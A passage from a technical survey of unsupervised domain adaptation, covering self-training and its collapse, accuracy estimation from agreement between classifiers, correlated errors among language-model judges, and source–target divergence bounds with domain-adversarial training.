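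Chen and colleagues tested whether self-training needs an accurate initial classifier, using coloured digits where colour matched the label in most source images but was random in the target. When colour matched 95% of the time, the source classifier had 82% accuracy on the target, and self-training raised this to 91%. When it matched 97% of the time, the source classifier started at 72%, and self-training lowered this to 67%. On celebrity photos where hair colour was correlated with gender only in the source, self-training raised accuracy from 81% to 88%. Even successful runs introduced some errors. In a two-class version of the digit task, self-training corrected 349 of 10,000 test predictions and made 86 correct ones wrong.

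### Correct neighbours that outvote wrong ones

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, explain how consistency training can remove wrong pseudo-labels. They treat two inputs as neighbours if small alterations can turn both into the same input. A class has *expansion* $c$ if every small group $V$ of its inputs has a neighbourhood $N(V)$ at least $c$ times as large:

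$$P(N(V)) \ge \min\{c\,P(V),\,1\},$$

where $P$ is the share of the class. Inputs from different classes should rarely be neighbours.

Suppose the old classifier mislabels 10% of a class, the expansion is 6, and the new classifier repeats those mistakes on 4% of the class.

1. The group's neighbourhood covers at least 24% of the class. At most 10% had wrong pseudo-labels, so at least 14% had correct ones.
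2. If the new classifier gives neighbours the same answer, it must mislabel that 14% too.
3. It then departs from the pseudo-labels on that 14% and on the 6% it corrected, or 20% in all. The true labelling departs from them on only 10%, so it fits better.

The same argument rules out any surviving group larger than 2% of the class. New mistakes can make up at most another 2%, so the error drops from 10% to 4% or less. In general, the new error is at most $2/(c-1)$ times the old one, plus a term for alterations that cross from one class into another. The theorem requires the expansion to be above 3 and less than a third of each class to be mislabelled.

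A developer cannot easily check whether the expansion condition holds, because it describes the whole distribution, and the images in any finite sample are too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues instead searched generated images and found correctly classified neighbours for typical misclassified ones. The condition fails in the earlier two-world example if the 40 scans with the new texture have no neighbours among the familiar scans. If the classifier mislabels all 40, there are no correct labels nearby to outweigh the wrong ones.

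In *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021) apply expansion to targets in which the mix of subgroups within a class has changed. For example, the new hospital might mostly see a subtype of tumour that was rare in the source. If small alterations connect the subtypes, labels can spread from the familiar subtype to the less familiar one. Cai and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier can improve on the source classifier that supplied the first labels, and report significant gains from consistency methods based on the theory.

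### Confirmation bias

Self-training tends to make a classifier more confident in its mistakes, which researchers call *confirmation bias*. The normal scan described earlier, for example, has a 60% predicted chance of tumour. If nothing else affects its score, ten steps on its hard pseudo-label raise the prediction to 91%, and about 20 raise it to 95%. The scan then passes a filter that accepts only predictions of at least 95%, even though its true log loss has risen from 0.92 to 3.0.

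Kumar and colleagues showed that even without a shift, one round of self-training can double a classifier's loss. A shift adds to the danger by making the pseudo-labels less accurate. In *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how closely a network's internal features for an image matched the weights of each class. For misclassified images with added noise or snow, the features were much closer to the wrong class than to the right one, and the gap grew with the severity of the corruption. Many of these mistakes were therefore too large for a small update to reverse. Their method trains the network towards several plausible classes, chosen by both feature distance and predicted probability. It beat Tent by 14.5 percentage points on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of corrupted photographs.

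### Collapse onto one class

In the extreme case, the classifier gives nearly every input the same label. Kang and Guo (2026) study this in *CAMA* for vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. Corrupting images makes their features more alike. In one test, adding noise raised the features' average cosine similarity from 0.79 to 0.92, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

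The paper's theorem covers the limit in which every image in a batch gets the same list of class probabilities, $p$. The objective is the entropy plus a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for departing from a reference distribution $\pi$ over the classes:

$$H(p) + \lambda\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{\pi_k} \;=\; (1-\lambda)\,H(p) - \lambda\sum_k p_k\log\pi_k.$$

When $\lambda$ is below 1, as in plain entropy minimisation ($\lambda = 0$), the objective rewards low entropy, and minimising it puts all the probability on a single class. When $\lambda$ is above 1, the coefficient of the entropy is negative, so the objective rewards spreading the probability. The only minimum is then $p_k \propto \pi_k^{\lambda/(\lambda-1)}$, which gives every class some probability.

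With a reference of 90% normal and 10% tumour, $\lambda = 2$ gives predictions of 98.8% normal and 1.2% tumour, and $\lambda = 10$ gives 92% and 8%. But because every scan has the same prediction in this limit, the classifier still labels all of them normal. The theorem only rules out giving one class all the probability. The classifier needs differences between predictions to tell scans apart, and the theorem assumes those differences have vanished.

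In experiments, some differences remained, and the penalty helped a great deal. On corrupted images from ten equally common classes, the model CLIP had 61.2% accuracy without adaptation, 62.0% with Tent and 79.5% with the paper's method. Tent's effect varied widely by type of corruption, raising accuracy on weather corruptions from 76.5% to 84.8% but lowering it on noise from 44.7% to 24.0%. On the corruptions where Tent collapsed, an average of 80% of its predictions went to one class.

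### Classes that merge before adaptation begins

Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, trace collapse to a bias present before the first update. They trained networks on data from one hospital, used Tent to adapt them to another hospital's data, and compared the predicted share of each class with the true share. They did the same with corrupted photographs.

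| Shift | Class | True share | Predicted share before adaptation | Predicted share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 2 to hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 2 to hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Clear photographs to heavy fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

At hospital 5, half the scans contained tumours, but the classifier labelled only 15% as tumours, so it missed at least 70% of the tumours from the start. According to Nielen and colleagues, the shift had moved the features of many tumours across the decision boundary, where they merged with those of normal scans. Tent can't move this boundary because it leaves the final layer fixed. Similar inputs get similar updates, so Tent pushes the merged group further into the "normal" region instead of splitting it. Each update leaves more scans on that side, which increases the bias in the next update.

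### Why accuracy rises and then falls

Adaptation can also help at first and fail later. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) ran Tent for 50,000 steps on many corrupted versions of a photograph collection. Accuracy rose, then began to fall at a point that depended on the dataset. To find out why, they measured how tightly the network's features clustered and how far the clusters lay from the class averages of clean images.

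The clusters tightened in more than 98% of cases, both while accuracy was rising and while it was later falling. During the rise, they stayed close to the clean averages, and more tightening went with larger gains (a correlation of 0.70). During the fall, they drifted away from those averages, and more drift went with larger losses (−0.79). The final layer still divides the feature space as it did for source images, so if a tight cluster drifts far enough, the whole cluster can get the wrong label.

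The early gains did not require the initial predictions to be correct. When Press and colleagues removed every image that the network initially classified correctly, 45% of the total, and adapted it to the rest, accuracy on separate images still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 when they used all the images. When they removed every image whose true label was among the network's ten best guesses, accuracy still rose by 7.9 points. The expansion theorem's conditions, which allow at most a third of each class to have wrong pseudo-labels, are therefore sufficient for improvement but evidently not necessary.

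### Remedies and how they fail

**Filtering.** Many methods skip inputs with uncertain predictions. One of them, DeYO, also checks whether scrambling the shapes in an image changes the prediction. In tests by Nielen and colleagues, DeYO raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) from 87.4% to 92.7% on breast tissue from different hospitals, but lowered it from 86.6% to 76.1% on tumours from four different organs. Filtering out uncertain predictions doesn't remove confident mistakes, and confirmation bias makes the model confident in its mistakes. Filtering may also discard useful data, since Press and colleagues' network learned a lot from images it had misclassified.

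Periodic resets limit how far a model can drift. RDumb, for example, returns the model to its original parameters every 1,000 steps. When Kang and Guo ran 15 corruptions in a row without resets, Tent and two newer methods lost between 10% and 52%. But in Nielen and colleagues' fog test, Tent's predictions concentrated on one class within a few hundred batches, well before a reset at step 1,000. Resets also conflict with adapting in small steps. On the rotated digits, returning to the source classifier at the final stage would cut accuracy from 88% to 32%.

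**Class-balance terms.** Nielen and colleagues divide each input's entropy by the share of all predictions that fall in its predicted class. When the model calls 85% of scans normal and 15% tumours, a scan it calls a tumour counts almost six times as much as one it calls normal. This raised balanced accuracy on the breast-tissue data to 96.5%, compared with 87.9% for Tent, and none of the hospital pairs collapsed.

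Those hospitals had about as many tumour scans as normal ones. If a target contained 10% tumours and the classifier labelled nearly every scan correctly, each scan labelled a tumour would count nine times as much as one labelled normal. One normal scan mistaken for a tumour could then outweigh several correctly labelled normal scans nearby. The closest test in the paper used photographs ordered so that a single class dominated each batch. The method's accuracy with its default setting was 38.2%, compared with 48.8% in the usual order. Averaging the shares over more batches raised the accuracy on the ordered photographs to 46.8%. The accuracy of ROID, an earlier method that also favours varied predictions, fell from 46.8% to 2.7%, although it rose from 64.6% to 86.4% with a different network.

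A penalty like Kang and Guo's needs a reference distribution, and the model's own average prediction is a poor choice because it contains the bias that the penalty is meant to correct. Using it lowered accuracy on the ten-class images from 79.5% to 68.0%. Kang and Guo estimate the reference from how the model ranks the classes, then move it towards equal shares. This did as well as using the true class shares, but the test favoured such an estimate because its classes were equally common.

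**Small steps.** Stage-by-stage training needs unlabelled data from the stages in between. A hospital that replaces its scanner overnight has none.

### Warning signs

Entropy can fall and clusters can tighten whether accuracy is rising or falling, so neither is useful as a warning. Other measurements are more informative, and most need no target labels.

| Warning sign | What the developer needs | How it can mislead |
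|---|---|---|
| One class receives far more predictions than expected, or its share keeps growing | Predictions and an expected share for each class | The class may really have become more common |
| The features of different inputs become more alike | Features of target inputs | The inputs themselves may have become more alike |
| Target features drift away from the source classes | Average features of each class, from labelled source data | These averages may be unavailable after deployment |
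| Many predictions on a fixed set of inputs change during adaptation | Predictions from before and after | The changes may be corrections |
| Accuracy falls on a sample of target inputs | Target labels | A small sample gives a noisy estimate |

Press and colleagues estimate the original model's accuracy from how much its predictions change during adaptation. They adapt the model for 1,000 steps and count how many of 1,000 predictions change, giving more weight to those that began with high confidence. They then convert the count into an accuracy using a curve fitted to other, labelled datasets. A count of 0 corresponds to about 76%, and a count of 100 to about 47%. Across 23 datasets, the estimate was off by 5.8 percentage points on average and by 21.6 at worst. This estimate would often distinguish a good starting classifier from a very poor one, but it could easily miss the difference between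 the 82% and 72% starts in the coloured-digit experiment, where self-training helped one classifier and harmed the other.

Testing the current model on even a small labelled target sample can show whether training has corrected or entrenched errors in such cases. A running average of past accuracy can hide a late collapse in accuracy. If a classifier is right on 90% of its first 9,000 scans and 50% of the next 1,000, its running average is still 86%. Nielen and colleagues therefore set aside a fifth of each medical target set and tested the final model on it.

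## Can agreement between independent sources of evidence reveal the error?

Self-training evaluates a classifier against its own predictions. With several classifiers that make errors independently, the rate at which they agree reveals how accurate each one is. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) applied this idea to patient records. Its model estimates how often each observer records the wrong answer, even when the patient's true response is unknown.

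### Accuracy from agreement

Suppose three classifiers label the new hospital's scans, half of which show tumours. Each classifier is equally accurate on tumours and normal scans, and their mistakes are independent. Classifiers 1 and 2, with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

$$a_{12} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2), \qquad\text{or}\qquad 2a_{12}-1 = (2p_1-1)(2p_2-1).$$

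Suppose classifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of scans, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The values of $2a-1$ are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves $(2p_1-1)^2$, so

$$p_1 = \tfrac12\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{0.48\times 0.32}{0.24}}\right) = \tfrac12(1+0.8) = 90\%.$$

The same calculation gives 80% for classifier 2 and 70% for classifier 3. The square root could also be −0.8, because classifiers with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree with each other just as often. The developer therefore has to know that the classifiers are better than chance.

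Two classifiers are not enough. An agreement rate of 74% fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, but also 98% and 75%.

Dawid and Skene's model allows more than two labels and a separate error rate for each true label. If $r_v$ is the answer from source $v$, the chance of seeing a particular combination of answers is

$$p(r_1,r_2,r_3) = \sum_j p(y=j)\prod_{v=1}^{3}p(r_v\mid y=j).$$

The EM algorithm fits the model by alternating between two steps. It uses the current error rates to estimate the probability that each label is the true one for each patient, then recalculates the error rates using those probabilities as fractional labels.

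All of this depends on the classifiers making mistakes independently. Suppose the same unusual stain misleads classifiers 1 and 2, so they are both wrong on 7.5% of scans instead of 2%. Their accuracies are unchanged, but they now agree on 85% of scans.

| Classifier | True accuracy | Estimate if mistakes are independent | Estimate if 1 and 2 share mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 98% |
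| 2 | 80% | 80% | 86% |
| 3 | 70% | 70% | 67% |

The formula treats the shared mistakes as correct answers. It also lowers its estimate for classifier 3, the only one that doesn't share them.

Training on this estimate can lower a classifier's true accuracy. If classifier 1 learns to copy classifier 2, they agree on every scan and the formula gives both an accuracy of 100%, but classifier 1's true accuracy has dropped from 90% to 80%. Retraining one network several times doesn't produce independent mistakes either. Some methods still estimate accuracy from the agreement between such copies, and others train networks to disagree.

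### Three views of one input

Dawid and Skene's model works with final answers, so it gives an error rate. Steinhardt and Liang extended the idea to the log loss and other losses that depend on the classifier's scores. They assume that the input splits into three parts, called views, that are independent given the label, and that each view adds its own term to the loss:

$$\ell(\theta;x,y) = A(\theta;x) - \big[f_1(\theta;x_1,y) + f_2(\theta;x_2,y) + f_3(\theta;x_3,y)\big].$$

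Here $f_v$ is the score that view $v$ gives to label $y$, and $A$ does not depend on the label. In logistic regression, each $f_v$ is a weighted sum of the features in one view, and $A$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Neural networks also fit this form if each view has its own network and the classifier adds their scores.

A scan, a blood test and a genetic test might serve as three views of a tumour, but they are not independent given the label "tumour" if large tumours show up clearly in all three and small ones in none. Steinhardt and Liang allow for this by using finer categories, such as small and large tumours, provided the scores distinguish those categories. In text, the three views can be the earlier words, the current word and the later words, which are independent given the current word's label in a hidden Markov model, a standard model of sequences.

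The estimate centres on three *conditional risk matrices*, one for each view:

$$(M_v)_{ij} = \mathbb{E}[f_v(\theta;x_v,i)\mid y=j].$$

Each entry is the average score that view $v$ gives to label $i$ when the true label is $j$. If $\pi_j$ is the frequency of label $j$ in the target, the risk is

$$R_T(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[A(\theta;x)] - \sum_j \pi_j\sum_{v=1}^{3}(M_v)_{jj}.$$

The first term needs only unlabelled inputs. The method obtains the rest as follows:

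1. For each target input, list the scores that each view gives to the possible labels. Call these lists $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$.
2. Multiply every entry of one list by every entry of the other two, and average the products over all target inputs. With $k$ labels this gives a $k\times k\times k$ table, or tensor.
3. Because the views are independent given the label, this table is a sum of one simple piece per label: $\mathbb{E}[h_1\otimes h_2\otimes h_3] = \sum_j \pi_j\, m_{1j}\otimes m_{2j}\otimes m_{3j}$, where $m_{vj}$ is column $j$ of $M_v$. Similar equations hold for single views and pairs.
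4. Solve these moment equations by tensor decomposition, which splits the table into its pieces and so recovers the matrices and the label frequencies.
5. Match the pieces to the labels in the way that gives the lowest risk.

The equations involve only averages, so the method needs no model of how the scores are distributed. With two views, step 2 gives an ordinary matrix, which many different sets of pieces can reproduce, so the risk is not identifiable in general. Steinhardt and Liang leave open whether two views could still give an upper bound on the risk. Two views do give one in the simple two-classifier case. If both classifiers are better than chance and agree on 74% of scans, each must be at least 74% accurate.

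Step 5 is necessary because unlabelled data cannot show which piece belongs to which label. If the digits 0 and 1 swapped names after training, the images would look the same. The method therefore reports an "optimistic risk", the lowest risk over all ways of naming the classes. For example, a two-label classifier that is wrong 90% of the time would appear to be wrong 10% of the time.

Steinhardt and Liang prove that the number of unlabelled examples needed does not depend on the number of features or parameters. It grows if one label is rare or if two labels produce similar average scores, and no amount of data is enough if the views carry no information about the label. The theorem does not assume covariate shift, any similarity between source and target, or a model that can express the true relationship between input and label.

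### Minimising the estimate

For logistic regression, the risk simplifies to

$$R_T(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[A(\theta;x)] - \theta\cdot\bar\phi, \qquad \bar\phi = \sum_{v=1}^{3}\mathbb{E}[\phi_v(x_v,y)],$$

where $\phi_v(x_v,y)$ is the list of features for view $v$ and label $y$. Only $\bar\phi$ depends on the missing labels, and it stays the same as $\theta$ changes. The developer can therefore estimate it once by tensor decomposition and then find the best $\theta$ by ordinary convex optimisation, which has no false minima to get stuck in.

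Training also requires a *seed model*, a classifier accurate enough to match each piece to its label. Source-only training or a few labelled target examples can provide one. The source labels are not used after that.

If the estimate of $\bar\phi$ is off by at most $\varepsilon$ and training limits the length of $\theta$ to $\rho$, the predicted risk is off by at most $\varepsilon\rho$ for every permitted classifier. The prediction may be that much too high for the best permitted classifier and that much too low for the chosen one, so the chosen classifier's true risk is at most $2\varepsilon\rho$ above that of the best. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\rho = 10$, the difference in log loss is at most 0.2. Entropy minimisation has no such guarantee, because its substitute labels change along with the classifier.

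Steinhardt and Liang tested the method on handwritten digits altered to provide three independent views. To make each image, they chose a digit, drew three random examples of it and took every third pixel from each. They then dimmed the target images by an amount that varied with distance from the centre, at distortion levels from 0 (no change) to 10. The method used 10,000 unlabelled target images to accurately estimate the risk of a classifier trained on 10,000 undistorted images. Error on held-out source images would be the same at every distortion level, so it could not have tracked the change.

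At low distortion, the adapted classifier did worse than the seed model, probably because of sampling error in the estimate. At high distortion, it did much better and came close to a classifier trained on labelled target images. The method also generally worked when the seed model had only 300 labelled examples, but the results varied more and the decomposition sometimes started from a poor solution. In those cases, Steinhardt and Liang trained a different seed model.

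The experiment uses images built to satisfy the three-view assumption, so it can't show how well the method works when the views are only roughly independent. The paper calls this assumption the most restrictive part of its approach.

### One score built from many weak signals

Most inputs don't divide neatly into three independent parts, but many have hundreds of features that depend on one another only weakly. Donmez, Balasubramanian and Lebanon (2010) used this weak dependence in *Unsupervised Supervised Learning II* to estimate the risk of linear classifiers with two labels. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of features, and sums of many weakly dependent quantities tend to follow a bell curve. The target scores should therefore form two overlapping bell curves, one for each label.

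If the developer knows how common each label is in the target, the method can fit the two curves to unlabelled scores and calculate the average loss from them. Suppose 30% of scans show tumours, and the classifier predicts "tumour" when the score is positive. The fitted curve for tumours has a mean of 1, the one for normal scans has a mean of −2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. About 15.9% of tumours then fall below zero and 2.3% of normal scans fall above it, so the predicted error rate is

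$$0.3\times 15.9\% + 0.7\times 2.3\% \approx 6.4\%.$$

The frequencies also show which curve belongs to which label, unless the labels are equally common. In the journal version of *Unsupervised Supervised Learning II*, Balasubramanian, Donmez and Lebanon (2011) show that knowing which label is more common is enough.

Donmez and colleagues trained classifiers to sort newsgroup posts by topic and tested them on posts with a different mix of subtopics. Across six tasks, the predicted log loss differed from the true one by 1.0% to 4.4%. In one task the true log loss was 0.71, slightly worse than the 0.69 from giving each label a 50% chance for every post, and the estimate was off by only 0.01. The exponential loss was much harder to estimate because a few extreme scores can dominate it.

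They also trained classifiers by choosing a starting point without labels and then minimising the estimate. The error rate fell to about 10% on Reuters news stories, 30% of which belonged to the category of interest, and to about the same level on images of the digits 1 and 2. Small errors in the assumed label frequencies did little harm to the Reuters classifier, but large ones made the method ineffective.

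Training works only if the bell-curve assumption holds for every classifier it might try. Suppose 30% of the stories come from one news agency with a distinctive style. A classifier that recognised the agency would also produce two well-separated curves of the right sizes, and so a low predicted risk, even if its scores were unrelated to topic. Each topic's scores would then form two humps instead of one, but the developer would not see this without labels. Balasubramanian, Donmez and Lebanon warn that the assumption may also fail when a classifier uses only a few features.

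### Relearning how to use an unreliable feature

Sometimes one part of the input has the same relationship to the label in every setting, while another part is informative but relates to the label differently from one setting to the next. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduces Stable Feature Boosting, which uses the first part to relearn how the second relates to the label.

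Their main example uses coloured digits with two labels. Shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time everywhere. Colour is a better guide in the source data, but its relationship to the label is reversed in the target. If the labels are equally common, the method works like this:

1. Train a classifier on shape alone, using labelled data from several source settings. For each digit it gives label 1 a probability of either 75% or 25%.
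2. For each target digit, draw a random pseudo-label with that probability. The pseudo-label is right $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 62.5\%$ of the time.
3. Train a second classifier to predict these pseudo-labels from colour. If 90% of red digits in the target truly have label 1, then $0.9\times0.625 + 0.1\times0.375 = 60\%$ of them get pseudo-label 1.
4. Correct for the noise in the pseudo-labels, whose accuracy follows from the first classifier's probabilities.
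5. Combine the evidence from shape and colour.

If $x_U$ is the unreliable feature, $\hat y$ the pseudo-label, and $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ the accuracies of the pseudo-labels on the two classes, the correction in step 4 is

$$P(y=1\mid x_U) = \frac{P(\hat y=1\mid x_U)+\epsilon_0-1}{\epsilon_0+\epsilon_1-1} = \frac{0.60+0.625-1}{0.625+0.625-1} = 0.90.$$

The second classifier recovers the true 90% even though more than a third of its training labels are wrong. If a digit has a 25% chance of label 1 based on its shape (odds of 1 to 3) and a 90% chance based on its colour (9 to 1), the combined odds are 3 to 1, or a 75% chance.

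Like the three-view method, this requires the parts of the input to be independent given the label. If the shape classifier made most of its mistakes on red digits, the second classifier would learn a false relation between colour and label. Two parts are enough here because the labelled source data already show how one of them relates to the label. The covariate shift assumption therefore has to hold only for the reliable feature, which can be weakly predictive if there are enough unlabelled data.

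On the coloured digits, a classifier trained only on source data reached 27.9% accuracy on the target. The method's reliable classifier reached 70.6% before adaptation and 88.1% afterwards, close to the 89.9% of a network trained on labelled target images. The gains on ordinary images were smaller. When Eastwood and colleagues adapted between photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, accuracy rose by 2 to 3 percentage points. On tumour slides from different hospitals, all the methods they compared performed about equally well after tuning.

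In one artificial dataset that violated the independence assumption, adaptation still raised accuracy from 74.9% to 88.6%. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the violation may have been weak in the target, or that a milder condition is enough. They think the biggest practical obstacle is that adaptation needs a reliable and well-calibrated first classifier.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

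Developers increasingly use language models to label data and to check other models' answers, but the models' errors can be correlated, even when the models come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set with three wrong options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Treating one model's answers as the correct labels made less accurate models look better than they were, because shared mistakes counted as correct.

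Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. If $\bar\varphi$ is the average correlation between the mistakes of two judges, $k$ judges are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\varphi} = \frac{9}{1+8\times0.391} \approx 2.2$$

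independent votes. At this level of correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their mistakes had been independent. Some of these items were ambiguous even to people, but on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step made their mistakes more alike.

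Dawid and Skene's method did not fix this. On the main dataset it was right on 70.7% of items, against 72.0% for a simple majority vote, and on another dataset it gained less than a point. Filtering by consistency also misses many errors. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), 1,213 of 2,014 wrong judgments were consistent enough to pass a filter with an 80% threshold.

Kohli concludes that the problem lies in the votes and that better ways of combining them can't solve it. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) reports more encouraging results. Its model includes a term for how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together, which can differ between true labels. With six language models as judges and no labels for fitting, it beat weighted majority voting by 8 percentage points at judging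 whether a passage was relevant to a question (90% against 82%), and by 7 points each at detecting toxic comments and checking summaries.

They also prove that ignoring dependence can cause errors that persist however many judges are added. In their construction, each judge is better than chance, but for one of the two labels the judges tend to vote almost as a block, sometimes for the wrong answer. A method that assumes independence treats a near-unanimous wrong vote as overwhelming evidence for the wrong label. If the method instead accounts for the block voting, it can infer the correct label from the unanimity itself, and its error approaches zero as judges are added.

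*JABER* (2026) describes a related approach to checking labels from people and models. The approach tracks both the probability that the current label is correct and the probability that the judges share a bias, so agreement between judges is not automatically treated as evidence for the label.

### Mistakes that leave no trace

A fourth classifier makes independence partly testable, because four classifiers have six pairwise agreement rates and only four unknown accuracies. If no set of accuracies fits all six rates, some of the mistakes are dependent. But dependent classifiers can also pass this test. Suppose any number of classifiers detect a certain stain instead of the tumour, each with 90% accuracy, and their mistakes about the stain are independent. If the stain matches the diagnosis on 80% of scans, their agreement rates are the same as those of independent classifiers with 90% accuracy,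 but their true accuracy is $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2 = 74\%$. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly concludes that judges' numerical scores and disagreements cannot identify an error common to all of them without outside evidence or further assumptions.

Contradictions can reveal some shared mistakes without labels. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give two models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share a mistake. Suppose they both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true claim. The 6 contradictions prove that the shared error rate is at least 6%, but the true rate is 10%.

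Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs drawn from 15 openly available models, after correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, but contradictions could prove only 2% to 11% false. Choosing models from different families helped little. In one comparison based on the models' internal activations, it lowered the correlation between their mistakes from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

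In the other 4 of the 100 pairs, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Their answers are consistent and look just like correct ones. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the frequency of these mistakes cannot be identified from unlabelled answers, because swapping which claim in a pair is true would turn a shared mistake into a correct agreement without changing any answer.

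## Does making source and target data look alike lower the target error?

Another approach starts from the error on labelled source data, which a developer can measure, and sets an upper limit on how much higher the target error can be. If the new hospital's scans looked just like the familiar ones, a classifier that is accurate on the familiar scans might also work on the new ones. Many methods therefore train a network to represent both sets of scans in the same way. Whether this lowers the target error depends partly on a quantity that a developer cannot measure from unlabelled data.

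### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the bound behind most of these methods. It compares the trained classifier $h$ with $h^*$, the rule in the allowed class that has the lowest combined error on source and target. Let $D_S(h,h')$ and $D_T(h,h')$ be the shares of source and target inputs on which two rules disagree. The *divergence* between source and target is twice the largest gap between these shares for any pair of rules:

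$$d = 2\max_{h,h'}\big|D_S(h,h') - D_T(h,h')\big|.$$

With two labels, the bound follows in three steps.

1. If $h$ is wrong about a target input, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two rules disagree, so $R_T(h) \le R_T(h^*) + D_T(h,h^*)$.
2. By the definition of the divergence, $D_T(h,h^*) \le D_S(h,h^*) + \tfrac12 d$.
3. If the two rules disagree on a source input, one of them is wrong, so $D_S(h,h^*) \le R_S(h) + R_S(h^*)$.

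Together these give

$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + \tfrac12 d + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = R_S(h^*) + R_T(h^*).$$

Suppose the classifier errs on 5% of source scans, and the best joint rule errs on 2% of source scans and 3% of target scans. The two then disagree on at most 7% of source scans. If the disagreement rate between any two rules differs by at most 10 points between the hospitals, these two disagree on at most 17% of target scans. Adding the joint rule's 3% target error gives a limit of 20% on the classifier's target error. This limit is the sum of the classifier's source error (5%), the largest difference in disagreement rates (10 points) and the joint rule's source and target errors combined (5%).

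A developer can estimate the first term from the labelled source data, and the second with a classifier that tells source inputs from target inputs, like the one used to estimate importance weights. If this classifier misclassifies 10% of each, the estimated divergence $d$ is $2(1-0.1-0.1) = 1.6$, and the second term, which is half of that, is 80 percentage points. An ordinary classifier gives only a lower limit on $d$, because a better one might find more differences, and finding the best one is usually intractable.

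Ben-David and colleagues tested the idea on product reviews, with clothing reviews as the target. For book and DVD reviews, the estimated divergence was so large that the bound gave no useful limit on the error. The bound still helped in choosing sources, since more distant product categories led to higher target error.

Estimating the joint error $\lambda$ requires target labels, and Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough of them would not need to adapt a source classifier. They treated $\lambda$ as negligible for the product reviews because a classifier that distinguishes positive words from negative ones should work for any product.

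Other bounds also contain a term that cannot be estimated without target labels. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2017) replaces the worst pair of classifiers with an average over many classifiers. This makes the divergence smaller, but estimating the last term still requires labels from both source and target. The paper's second bound combines the classifiers' disagreement on target inputs with their source errors, but it still includes a term for target inputs unlike any in the source.

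### Domain-adversarial training

The bound also applies to a network's *features*, the list of numbers that it computes from each input before choosing a label. If source and target features have the same distribution, their divergence is zero. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced a way to train features towards this goal, and *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes it in more detail. The network has a feature extractor $g$, a label head $h$ that predicts the class, and a domain head $c$ that predicts whether the input came from the source or the target. Each training step works as follows:

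1. The extractor computes features for a batch of labelled source scans and unlabelled target scans.
2. The label head classifies the source scans, and the resulting loss updates both the label head and the extractor.
3. The domain head guesses the hospital for every scan and updates its own parameters to guess better.
4. Before the domain head's gradient reaches the extractor, a *gradient reversal layer* multiplies it by a negative constant. The extractor therefore changes in the direction that makes the hospitals harder to tell apart.

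As a formula, this is

$$\min_{g,h}\,\max_{c}\;\big[L_{\text{label}}(h,g) - \alpha\,L_{\text{domain}}(c,g)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the alignment.

If the new hospital's stain makes its slides more purple, the domain head will use any feature that records colour to tell the two hospitals' slides apart. The reversed gradient weakens that feature. If cell shape is enough to diagnose the tissue, the classifier stays as accurate on the source and may do much better on the target. But chance-level accuracy from the domain head does not prove that the source and target features match, because a larger or better-trained head might still separate them.

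### Matching moments and moving distributions

Some methods compare the two sets of features directly, without a domain head. Napoli and White (2025), in *Variance Matters*, describe two common measures. *Correlation alignment* (CORAL) takes the squared difference between the source and target covariance matrices, which record how much the features vary and how they vary together. The *maximum mean discrepancy* maps the features to a richer space and compares the averages there:

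$$\Big\lVert\,\mathbb{E}_S[\phi(z)] - \mathbb{E}_T[\phi(z)]\,\Big\rVert^2,$$

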